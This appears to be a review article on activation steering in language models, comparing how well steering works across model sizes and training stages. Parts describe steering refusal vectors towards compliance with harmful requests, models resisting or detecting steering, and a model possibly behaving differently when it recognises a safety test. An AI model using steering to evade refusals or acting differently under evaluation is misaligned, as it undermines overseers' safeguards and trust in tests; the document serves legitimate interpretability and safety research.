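# How the effect of activation steering varies with model size and post-training

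## What activation steering does and how its effect is measured

Activation steering changes what a language model does while it runs. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, transforms those lists in stages, and uses the last one to compute the probability of each possible next word. The intermediate lists are the model's activations. To steer the model, a researcher adds another list, the steering vector, to the activations at one or more stages. The model's weights, which are numbers set during training, do not change. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, contrasts the method with fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and with prompting, which changes only the input. Researchers have used steering to make chat models flatter their users less and to raise scores on mathematics tests. They disagree about how the effect changes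 as models grow and go through more training, in large part because their studies measured different things and used different kinds of vectors.

### From contrasting prompts to a steering vector

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one activation vector for each token. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward step, which processes each token's vector separately. Each step adds its output to the token's vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Researchers can add a vector of their own to the residual stream in the same way, and every later layer then computes on the changed sum.

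*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used an early version of the method, which took the difference between the activations for a single pair of prompts, one with the wanted property and one with its opposite (love and hate, for instance). Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with hundreds, which averages out much of the noise. Many later studies build on their version, contrastive activation addition.

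It starts from questions with two possible answers. One of them proposes to make the model use more slang and asks whether it consents, with A for yes and B for no. The researcher makes two copies of the question, ends one with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the opposite letter, runs the model on both, and records the activations at one chosen layer, at the position of the letter. The copies differ in a single token, so subtracting one record from the other removes most of what has nothing to do with the behaviour. The average of these differences over all N pairs is the steering vector:

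v = (1/N) Σ (a₊ − a₋)

where a₊ and a₋ are the activations for the two copies. Later, while the model writes its answer to some new prompt, the researcher adds the vector back in:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream as the model computed it, h′ is what the next layer receives, and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes towards the opposite behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt. They tried every layer to choose where to add it. In Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from Meta with 7 billion weights, steering had the largest effect at layer 13 and its neighbours. Computing a vector takes under five minutes on a single graphics processor.

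A model might change its answers simply because its activations were disturbed. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) therefore compares steering vectors with random control vectors of the same length. If a random vector changes the answers as much as the steering vector does, the effect can't be attributed to the steering vector's direction.

### Computed and trained vectors

The averaging recipe produces a computed vector. It uses no test scores and leaves only the layer and the strength to tune. A trained vector comes from gradient descent, the procedure that normally sets a model's weights through many small adjustments, each in the direction that improves some measured goal. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, added one vector at the end of every layer, set all its entries to zero, and trained only these vectors.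 The model made several attempts at each of thousands of mathematics problems and earned a reward for every correct answer in the required form. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, this training raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 66.0% to 87.2%. Training all of the model's weights in the same way also gave 87.2%.

Trained steering vectors can rival full training, so their gains aren't comparable to those of vectors computed by averaging activation differences. If a small model gets trained vectors and a large one gets computed vectors, the difference in their gains comes mostly from the method. Any comparison of model sizes therefore has to use one kind of vector.

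The effect of steering also depends on how many layers it acts on. Contrastive activation addition normally acts at one layer, whereas the trained vectors just described act at all of them. In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector at one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When the model drew each token at random according to its probabilities, the vectors at most layers gave some gain, but none matched steering at all layers. When the model always took the most probable token, several single-layer vectors matched it. The vector at the Qwen model's last layer mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without steering, gave a gain of 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of that vector's gain.

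### The training stages of a checkpoint

Steering experiments use checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at some point in its training, and these checkpoints can have very different training histories. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a large body of text. All later training is called post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which released checkpoints from every stage. The institute trained one base model into two versions: an instruction-tuned model called Instruct, which answers requests directly, and a reasoning-trained model called Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers.

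The second type of reasoning ability can come from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek applied this directly to a base model, rewarding correct answers and use of a set format. Training raised the accuracy of the resulting model, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A model trained this way is RL-trained, while a distilled model learns by imitating reasoning that a stronger model wrote. DeepSeek made distilled models in several sizes from existing Qwen and Llama models. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the Qwen ones learned from about 800,000 samples curated with R1, and none of the distilled models went through reinforcement learning at this step.

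Checkpoints often don't fit these labels neatly. Olmo 3 Think was trained first by imitation, then on better and worse answers, then by reinforcement learning. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) classes Alibaba's QwQ-32B as mixed for a similar reason. Even "base" is a loose term. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and reasoning traces into the later part of base training, so the base checkpoint already has some of what post-training usually teaches.

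### Changing a behaviour

Steering studies pursue two goals that are easy to confuse. The first is to change a behaviour, such as the tone of a reply, which of two tools the model calls, or whether it gives a particular false answer. The model can usually produce either behaviour already, so the vector only has to change which one it produces. The second goal is to raise a score on a test of reasoning, truthfulness or knowledge, which requires the model to give more correct answers than before.

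Panickssery and colleagues measured the effect of steering on both behaviour and knowledge in Llama 2 13B Chat. Adding their vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) at a strength of 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83. Adding a corrigibility vector at the same strength, one layer later, raised the average probability of the correct answer on two-option knowledge questions from 0.63 to 0.64. They welcomed the small change in the second measure because it meant that steering did little damage. The results also suggest that steering can change a model's behaviour substantially while barely improving its score on a knowledge test.

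The simplest measure for the first goal is the rate of behaviour change, which is the percentage of test questions on which the steered model shows the behaviour minus the percentage without steering. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) uses a finer one. It subtracts the model's raw score for the opposite answer from its raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour, repeats this at steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fits a straight line to the results. The slope, called steerability, is how much the difference in scores changes per unit of strength. Averages of either measure can hide variation between questions. Across 40 datasets, Tan and colleagues found that the effect varied widely from one question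 to the next, and in several datasets nearly half of the questions moved the wrong way.

Increasing the steering strength increases the effect only up to a point. When Hao and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B Instruct, the target behaviour became more frequent up to a strength of 2 and then less frequent, and at much higher strengths the model wrote gibberish. The usable range is the set of strengths at which steering has its intended effect and the output is still coherent. Finding this range requires a separate check on coherence, so for open-ended questions Hao and colleagues had another model grade each answer once for behaviour and once for coherence, and multiplied the two grades. A strength of 2 can be a large change to one model's activations and a small change to another's, so studies need to match strengths to each model's own scale before comparing models.

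### Raising a score

Four benchmarks, or standard tests, come up often. GSM8K, from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), has 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, each with a final answer that a program can check by exact match. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as one about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

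TruthfulQA does not fit neatly under either of the two goals. It counts an answer as truthful if the answer asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes. When the model writes its own answers, a vector that only makes it more hesitant can therefore raise the truthfulness score without making it more knowledgeable. Lin and colleagues also grade how informative the answers are, and steering results that omit this grade are hard to interpret.

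Papers usually report the gain from steering as points gained, which is the steered score minus the unsteered score in percentage points. If steering takes a small model from 40% to 50% and a large one from 80% to 90%, both gain 10 points. The share of errors removed, which is the points gained divided by the unsteered model's error rate, is a sixth for the small model (10/60) and half for the large one (10/20). A chart of points gained against model size would therefore show steering as equally effective in both models, but a chart of the share of errors removed would show it as three times as effective in the large one.

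The choice between reporting points gained and the share of errors removed matters most near the top of a benchmark, where strong models now score. Ettinger and colleagues report 96.2% on MATH for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, so no method could add more than 3.8 points. The share of errors removed corrects for this limit, but it becomes unreliable when few errors remain, because some of them come from flaws in the test. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that under 2% of GSM8K problems have serious flaws, but for a model that scores 97%, those problems could account for most of the remaining errors.

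Another measure is the share of gap recovered, which is the points gained divided by the difference in score between a model and its further-trained version. Venhoff and colleagues use it to measure how much of the gain from reasoning training a steered base model can reproduce. Their method is much more elaborate than the plain steering formula. They train 5 to 15 vectors for each base model, one for each kind of reasoning step, and use the activations of the matching reasoning-trained model to pick which vector to add and at which tokens, while a small network sets the strength. For Qwen2.5-7B and an RL-trained version of it, the GSM8K scores were 71.5% for the base model, 90.7% for the steered base model and 93.4% for the RL-trained model. The same result can be reported as 19.2 points gained, about 67% of errors removed or about 88% of the gap recovered. The share of gap recovered can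 exceed 100%, as it did for their smallest RL-trained pair on one set of MATH problems, where the steered base model slightly outscored the trained one.

All of these measures depend on the unsteered score, which can differ widely between studies. In their bias-only study, Sinii and colleagues recorded 0.63% on GSM8K for the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, while Venhoff and colleagues recorded 51.9% on the same benchmark for a base model of the same name. Sinii and colleagues sampled answers at random and rewarded only a correct answer inside a box. Venhoff and colleagues always took the most probable token and had another language model judge whether the answer was right. The low score probably reflects a failure to answer in the required format much more than a failure at arithmetic. Trained vectors brought the model to 73.8%, which is a gain of 73 points from the lower starting score but only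 22 from the higher one.

### Three views of size and training

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that contrastive activation addition became less effective from the 7B to the 70B version of Llama 2. Results like theirs support the view that larger models are harder to steer. But Hao and colleagues got the same peak effect in Llama 3 70B as in the 8B version, with less damage to the text at high steering strengths, which favours the view that larger models can be steered as well as smaller ones or better. The third view is that size matters less than what post-training has left unused in the network. This view relies on the working assumption of Sinii and colleagues that a steering vector can strengthen what is already in the network but cannot add anything new.

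## The view that larger models are harder to steer

A larger model usually has more layers and longer activation vectors, so more computation happens between the point where a researcher adds a vector and the final choice of word. Some people therefore expect a single added vector to have less effect in a larger model, and some expect steering to stop working altogether. If models need ever stronger steering to change their answers as they grow, but their text still becomes incoherent at the same strength, eventually no strength will change the answer and leave the text coherent. People who expect steering to weaken with size cite a refusal experiment on Llama 2, an informal test on Google's Gemma 3 models, and a study in which a 70B model sometimes returned to its topic while a vector was still pushing it away.

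### Refusal in Llama 2

Ali and colleagues tested the chat versions of Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B. Each of their questions pairs a harmful request, such as one for help stealing money, with an answer that refuses and one that complies. They computed a refusal vector for each layer and scaled it to the average length of the difference vectors in their data. They then steered each layer separately, adding its vector at every token, and recorded how much the probability of the refusing answer changed. Because this sweep found the best layer for each model, a badly chosen layer can't explain a weak result in the larger models.

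The researchers summarised the decline in peak effect with a curve:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

Here x is the number of weights in billions and y is the peak effect. For the 7B model the exponential term is about 0.127, so y is about 0.21. For 13B the term falls to 0.010 and y to 0.09. For 70B the term is less than a trillionth, which leaves y at 0.08. Nearly all of the drop therefore occurs between 7B and 13B, and the further fivefold increase to 70B lowers y by only about 0.01. Read literally, the curve predicts that a model with a trillion weights would respond as well as the 70B one. Because the curve levels off at 0.08, it doesn't support the idea that steering will stop working in larger models.

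The curve also has three constants, fitted to three models on one behaviour. A curve of this shape can pass exactly through any three points that fall and then level off, so the fit doesn't test whether the decline is exponential.

At every size, steering towards compliance worked much better than steering towards refusal. Ali and colleagues suspect that post-training had already pushed the chat models close to maximum refusal, which left more room to steer them towards compliance. This might also explain part of the size trend, if the larger chat models refused more often before steering. The best layers for the two directions were two layers apart in the 7B model, one apart in the 13B model and identical in the 70B model. The researchers took this as a hint that larger models might allow more precise steering, provided the vector is added at the right layer.

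The vectors added to the larger models may also have been shorter relative to the residual stream. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measures steering strength as the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the residual stream at that layer. Ali and colleagues scaled their vectors relative to other difference vectors, so this ratio could have varied with model size.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, cite the Llama 2 result and reply that uncalibrated strengths can make the effect of steering appear to rise with model size as easily as to fall. They steered Qwen3 base models towards concepts such as Paris and measured how much this raised the probability of words for Paris relative to words for a control such as Tokyo. With raw vectors, one fixed strength and a layer picked in advance, the effect grew steadily from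 0.6B to 14B. But that fixed strength corresponded to between 12% and 27% of the residual stream's norm, depending on the model, with no consistent relation to size.

They then set the strength as a fraction of that length, used some concepts to choose the layer and the fraction, and scored the models on others. The effect now rose by 0.31 per doubling of size, but this trend was not significant (95% confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73). Steering also had a clearly positive effect in all five models they tested between 24B and 72B, though they searched more coarsely for the best setting. Among smaller models, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23 between 160 million and 6.9 billion weights in the Pythia family.

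This reply weakens the Llama 2 result but does not overturn it, partly because making a model mention Paris is a different task from making it refuse. Also, when Wu and colleagues varied the units and the choice of layer separately, no combination showed a significant trend, not even raw units at a fixed layer. The rise they first saw appeared only when they also used a particular measure of the output. Units are therefore one possible cause of the decline in Llama 2, and rerunning the refusal test at matched relative strengths would show how much of the decline they explain.

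### Pushing Gemma 3 towards a false answer

The 2026 post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* makes the stronger prediction that the usable range will disappear. Its author wanted to see whether steering could make a model assert something false. This was a stand-in for what safety researchers want to do, which is to make a model behave as it would in ordinary use even when it recognises a safety test.

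The test question was what type of bird a caracara is (it's a falcon). To make the steering vector, the author took the activations at "owl" in a sentence calling the caracara an owl and subtracted the activations at "hawk" in the matching sentence. The author raised the steering strength in steps and counted the answers that contained "owl". The author also gave the steered models five simple Python problems to see how much ability they retained.

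The smaller Gemma 3 models were much easier to push into the error. The larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer, so they had no usable range of steering strengths for this question. The author tried two more questions, about a capital city and a planet, on only the three smaller models. The usable range again narrowed with size, although the planet question was unexpectedly easy to steer.

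The author bases the word "soon" in the title on an analogy with how quickly models came to recognise tests. In March 2024, Claude 3 Opus remarked that one of its tests looked unrealistic. By February 2026, the evaluator Apollo Research could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 deceived less in its tests partly because it recognised them. The author thinks resistance to steering could develop at a similar pace. It may, but a model can recognise a test from the text of the prompt alone, and this history includes no measurements of how models respond to an added vector.

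The experiment is small. It has three questions, each with a vector from a single pair of words, and only five coding problems, so one extra failure can shift the edge of the usable range a lot. The first pair is also a strange choice, since neither "owl" nor "hawk" is the right answer. The author acknowledges much of this, writing "I'm not very good at steering" in a reply to a commenter. The author thinks that a specific, well-known fact may be an unusually hard target, and finds the difference between sizes more worrying than the overall difficulty. Commenters recommended steering more layers and asking more varied questions. One of them had tested a different method, which steers along directions taken from the model's weights. That commenter tried it on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters and saw no clear limit.

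A larger experiment of the same kind found a smaller difference between model sizes. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, took 150 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and computed vectors to steer models towards a plausible wrong answer to each. Averaged over six strengths, steering made Qwen2.5 7B give the targeted wrong answer in 24.2% of trials and Qwen2.5 32B in 21.2%. The larger model's rate was lower, as predicted, but with 900 trials per model the difference could be due to chance. The rate varied far more between model families, from 33.0% for Llama 3 8B to 14.1% for Gemma 2 9B, which are almost the same size.

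At the highest strength, 55% of the 32B model's answers were incoherent, so the failure described in the post also happens elsewhere. But it doesn't get sharply worse from 7B to 32B in this family, and Hao and colleagues found a wider usable range in Llama 3 70B than in Llama 3 8B.

### Restarts under off-topic steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) describe a more visible kind of resistance. They took their steering vectors from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to break activations into many directions, each often matching one recognisable topic. They asked models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, and steered every token of the answer towards an unrelated topic.

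In one case, researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability and steered it towards body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with an explanation of probability. Claude 4.5 Haiku graded the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

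The researchers adjusted each vector's strength until first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100. This avoids much of the problem with units, because steering then disrupts the models to about the same degree. They counted a response as resistant only if the model explicitly started over and the last attempt scored higher than the first.

| Model | Steered responses | Depth of the steered layer | Restarted and improved |
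|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4,877 | 41% | 3.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4,914 | 48% | under 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4,668 | 62% | under 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,512 | 59% | under 1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4,948 | 62% | under 1% |

Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 responses, so steering clearly triggers the behaviour. The behaviour also appeared at a similar rate, 3.6%, when the researchers steered the 70B model with vectors computed from Wikipedia topics. When the prompt told the 70B model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of responses, and successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%. The same instruction had less effect on the smaller models.

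McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic openings that the steered 70B model had written, placed them at the start of new answers, and let the same model continue without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. When steering stayed on for the same questions, the model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and active steering makes restarts rarer and less likely to help. Large models may seem to resist steering largely because they are better at continuing sensibly from a bad opening, which would not mean that their layers absorb the vector.

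The improvement after a restart is harder to explain, since the vector keeps acting on every token. The researchers compared steered continuations in 447 of these episodes. Continuations scored 8.7 on relevance with no opening text and 30.4 after an on-topic opening of matched length, while the model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. So ordinary on-topic context accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from the corrective wording, which may keep the model on topic better than generic on-topic text does, or from something inside the network. The researchers found 26 autoencoder directions that seemed related to self-correction, and switching them off reduced successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Switching off random directions with similar activity caused no reduction.

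McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that none of this isolates the effect of size. They tested five models from two families, and the 70B model comes from a later Llama release than the 8B one. Gemma 2 27B is more than three times as large as Llama 3.1 8B, yet both stayed below 1%. Training can also change the rate at a fixed size. After the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on artificial examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

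The steered layer is a further difference. The researchers steered the 70B model earlier in the network than any of the others, after finding that this layer gave clearer examples of resistance. They suspect that an early vector leaves more layers in which to correct it. That may be true, but it means that the model with the highest rate also had the most favourable setting. (They chose the layer for Gemma 2 27B in a similar way, from two candidates.)

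Even in the 70B model, more than 96% of steered responses contained no successful restart, though some of these may include silent recoveries, which the measure does not count. The result also transfers poorly to steering meant to raise a test score, because a vector that helps with the task produces no off-topic text, which is the main trigger for a restart.

### Why a larger network might resist

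Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector with later computation. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and Llama 3 70B has 80, so a vector added at the same relative depth passes through many more layers in the larger model. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tracked a vector added to Llama 3.1 8B and found that its trace in the residual stream decayed exponentially over the later layers, while the activations drifted back towards their unsteered values.

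The same experiments show that later layers also use the vector. Hahami and colleagues added it to one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. The model identified the correct sentence up to 88% of the time when they added the vector at an early layer, but did no better than chance when they added it at a late one. In a version with five sentences, the correct answer emerged gradually between layers 4 and 20. Extra layers can therefore weaken a vector's direct trace while strengthening its effect on the output. The trace may even fade without the effect fading, because Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that later layers in Gemma 2 9B turn added vectors into new directions. Each of these studies traced vectors through a single model, so neither shows which tendency dominates as models grow.

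The post's author suspects that redundant recall explains the Gemma 3 result. A larger model may retrieve a fact through several routes spread over many layers, so one vector can't override them all. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) provide some basis for this idea in *The Hydra Effect*. When they removed the output of one attention layer while a model was recalling facts, another attention layer compensated. If redundancy is the cause, though, steering should be hardest for well-known facts, and there is little reason to expect difficulty in steering the tone of a reply.

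Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, from models of several families and sizes. They found self-repair in every family, but it was incomplete and varied so much from token to token that it sometimes overcompensated. They did not report that self-repair grows with model size.

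By their rough estimate, about 30% of self-repair comes from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. Removing an attention head usually shortens the stream, so the division magnifies what is left. This part of self-repair shouldn't protect a model against steering, because an added vector usually lengthens the stream, and the division then shrinks the model's original signal.

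A newer account makes self-repair look less like a defence. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models of 7B to 9B judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carry about half of the verdict. The researchers varied the true-or-false signal in these neurons and measured how much units in later layers contributed to the correct verdict. Most of them followed a straight line:

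E(λ) = own + γλ

E is the contribution of the later unit, and "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the varied neurons. λ is the amount of signal left in those neurons, with 1 meaning intact, 0 gone and −1 reversed. Of 81 later units, 52 had a negative γ. These units oppose the signal even when it is intact, and their opposition weakens in proportion to the signal, which looks like a repair.

If counterweights act on an added vector in the same way, they cancel a fixed proportion of it, and a researcher can make up the loss with a higher steering strength as long as the text stays coherent. Steering would become less efficient but would still be possible. Ahmad and colleagues tested models of nearly the same size, so their results don't show whether the proportion grows with model size.

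Only one of the proposed mechanisms has direct evidence on model size. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations that two different prompts produced after the first layer, moved from one to the other in 50 small steps, and tracked how the output changed. For unrelated prompts, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. They concluded that activation space contains stable regions, within which a small change to the activations has almost no effect on the output. Across 1,000 pairs of prompts, the jump became steeper as model size increased from 1B to 7B in the OLMo family and from 0.5B to 7B in Qwen2. It also became steeper as training went on.

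Stable regions could explain why weak steering does nothing in a large model, but a steeper boundary is not necessarily more distant. If the boundary doesn't move, a larger model would respond more abruptly to increasing strength, but its answer would change at about the same strength. Most of the experiments also concern the first layer, whereas steering usually happens much deeper. In Qwen2 1.5B, the jump was still present after the seventh layer, but smoother. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. Gemma 3 came out after they wrote and may behave differently, but stable regions are a doubtful explanation for the caracara result.

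### Models that detect steering

A model that could tell it was being steered might be able to compensate, and a larger model might compensate better. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested whether models can detect steering, though not whether they compensate for it, by training seven instruction-tuned models to report whether a vector had been added and which concept it represented. The best, Qwen2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts that had not appeared in training, with no false alarms. The larger model detected more in both families tested at two sizes, with the rate rising from 85.5% at 7B to 95.5% at 32B in Qwen2.5, and from 43.3% at 8B to 86.9% at 70B in Llama 3.

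They then repeated the PopQA test and found that the trained models were easier to steer. The targeted wrong answer became more frequent in all five models they tested, by 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points. Its rate rose from 24.2% to 28.6% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 21.2% to 34.8% in Qwen2.5 32B, so after the training the larger model was easier to push into an error than the smaller one.

The untrained models seemed more resistant to steering partly because strong steering often made them incoherent, and an incoherent answer doesn't count as the targeted wrong one. The trained models stayed fluent at the same strengths and often gave the targeted wrong answer. Similarly, the larger Gemma 3 models failed to give the false answer because their text became incoherent, not because they kept giving the right one.

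The training also damaged the models. Gemma 2 9B, which had the largest increase in wrong answers, fell from 82.8% to 13.0% on GSM8K. Qwen2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23% before any steering. The experiment shows that a model can reliably report an added vector and still follow it. It doesn't show that awareness of steering makes a model more vulnerable, because the increase in wrong answers may be due more to this damage than to detection itself. Fonseca Rivera and Africa think real resistance would probably require training a model to answer correctly while someone steers it, which they didn't do with any of their models.

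## The view that larger models steer as well or better

A computed steering vector works only if the difference between two sets of activations is a direction that represents the behaviour. Larger models may represent behaviours and concepts with less unrelated information mixed in, so the same method would give them a better vector. Their text may also stay coherent under steering that would make a small model write gibberish. Proponents can cite a comparison of two sizes of Llama 3, a study of how models choose tools, and a few experiments on much larger models.

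### Llama 3 at 8B and 70B

Hao and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 towards personality traits, political bias and safety-related behaviours such as honesty and power-seeking. They computed the steering vectors from one part of a set of two-option questions and tested them on the rest. After trying every layer, they chose layer 15 of 32 in the 8B model and layer 29 of 80 in the 70B model. They then varied the steering strength from −10 to 10.

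Averaged over the behaviours, the 8B model reached its peak effect at a strength of 2, and the 70B model reached the same peak at a strength of 6. Hao and colleagues describe the 70B curve as a horizontally scaled version of the 8B one. They found no sign of the decline that Ali and colleagues saw in Llama 2.

A difference in units would stretch the curve in the same way. The researchers did not scale their vectors to the length of the residual stream, and they leave the best ratio between the two to future work. If the 70B model's vectors were a third as long as the 8B model's, relative to each model's residual stream, a strength of 6 in the 70B model would be the same relative push as a strength of 2 in the 8B model. The wider range of strengths is therefore weak evidence that the larger model tolerates more steering. The height of the peak doesn't depend on the units, because the sweep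 passes through each model's best strength either way. On this test, the 70B model steers as well as the 8B model, but not clearly better.

Models with equal peaks could still have started from different levels, and Hao and colleagues point out that a model that is honest 95% of the time can become at most 5 points more honest.

They also wrote 540 new questions meant to resemble what users ask, and had Llama 3 70B Instruct grade the answers. As steering strength increased, coherence fell much faster in the 8B model than in the 70B one. But steering made no obvious difference to the target behaviour on these questions in either model, so the result shows how well each model stays coherent under steering, not how well it can be steered. The grader was an unsteered copy of the 70B model, so its grades may have favoured that model's style of answer.

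### Knowledge scores at the same strength

Hao and colleagues conclude in their abstract that larger models resist the damage from steering better. Their own results on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, point the other way. They steered both models at a strength of 2, with vectors computed from between 1 and 89 pairs of examples, and recorded the average change from the unsteered score:

| Pairs of examples | 1 | 3 | 5 | 21 | 55 | 89 |
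|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −30.7% | −4.8% | +3.2% | +2.1% | +3.2% | +3.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | −60.0% | −17.3% | −9.0% | −13.8% | −7.4% | −8.4% |

Negative numbers in these figures must be losses, although the original caption calls the figures "degradation", which would make them gains. The researchers write that more examples cause less damage and that 89 pairs worked best for the 8B model and 55 for the 70B, and the figures for those pair counts are the highest in their rows. With many examples, the 70B model lost 7% to 8% and the 8B model lost nothing.

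Unequal units of steering strength can't easily explain this result. Steering has its peak effect at a strength of 2 in the 8B model and 6 in the 70B model. Judged by the effect on behaviour, the 70B model was therefore steered less strongly at a strength of 2, yet it lost more than the 8B model.

The 8B model's gain may be noise. The researchers used MMLU's development questions, which number only five per subject and 285 in all, so a gain of 3.7% is about ten questions at most. The 70B model's loss is harder to dismiss because it appears with every number of examples. Steering may damage a large model's knowledge before its grammar, in which case a grader looking for coherent text would miss the harm. Lost knowledge matters more than clumsy sentences when the goal of steering is to raise a test score.

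### Switching the tool that a model calls

A much clearer rise with size appears in a study of tool calling, in which a model writes the name of a program, such as `get_weather` or `send_email`, together with its inputs. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tried to make models call a different tool from the one the user's request needed. (They are a different team from the Wu and colleagues who steered Qwen3 models towards Paris.)

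For each of 15 tools, they took two example requests and averaged the model's last-layer activations at the final token of the prompt, just before the tool's name. They then subtracted the first tool's average from the second's to get a steering vector, and added it once, at a strength of 0.7, while the model processed a new request for the first tool. A strength of 1 would move an average request for the first tool to the average for the second. The attempt succeeded only if the model then wrote the second tool's full name.

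The 15 tools form 210 ordered pairs. Wu and colleagues also steered models between real programming interfaces (APIs) from two benchmarks, using 30 pairs from each of three sets: airline APIs, shop APIs, and a mixed collection called ToolBench.

| Model | 15 tools | Share of reachable pairs | Airline | Retail | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 31% | 40% | 60% | 7% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 72% | 57% | 10% | 37% |
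| Gemma 3 12B | 73% | 93% | 70% | 47% | 30% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78% | 99% | 47% | 43% | 33% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 45% | 57% | 57% | 23% | 13% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 69% | 87% | 60% | 37% | 20% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 71% | 90% | 77% | 50% | 30% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 77% | 98% | 70% | 77% | 30% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 78% | 99% | 60% | 37% | 33% |

On the 15-tool test, the unsteered models in this table wrote the target tool's name in at most 3% of pairs. In three models with 4B to 8B parameters, random vectors of the same length switched the tool in at most three of the 210 pairs.

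The rates stop at 78% because a vector added once at the last layer can change only the first token the model writes, and four of the tool names begin with `get`. When the researchers steer a weather request towards `get_news`, the model writes `get` and then finishes the name as `get_weather`. The other 11 tools can each be reached from 14 starting points, which makes 154 pairs. The model can also be switched from each of those 11 tools to at most one `get` tool, which adds 11 pairs. At most 165 of the 210 pairs are therefore reachable, or 79%. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 14B each switched 163, and Qwen 3 8B switched 161, so the test can show almost no further improvement above about 8B.

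The small models' low rates are due more to the steering strength used than to a limit on what steering can do to them. In a smaller test with 20 pairs, Gemma 3 1B switched in 45% of pairs at a strength of 0.7, 85% at a strength of 1 and 100% at a strength of 2. At the same strengths, Qwen 3 0.6B switched in 50%, 90% and 100%. The only instruction-tuned model that never responded was the smallest, Gemma 3 270M. All the models of 4B and above began switching in more than half of pairs at strengths between about 0.50 and 0.61, and the 4B models needed about the same strength as the 27B model. A researcher who tuned the strength separately for each model might therefore have found little difference between a 1B model and a 27B one.

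Weak tool calling doesn't explain Gemma 3 1B's switching rate. Without steering, the model named the right tool for only 53% of the pairs, but its switching rate was still 32% when the researchers counted only those pairs.

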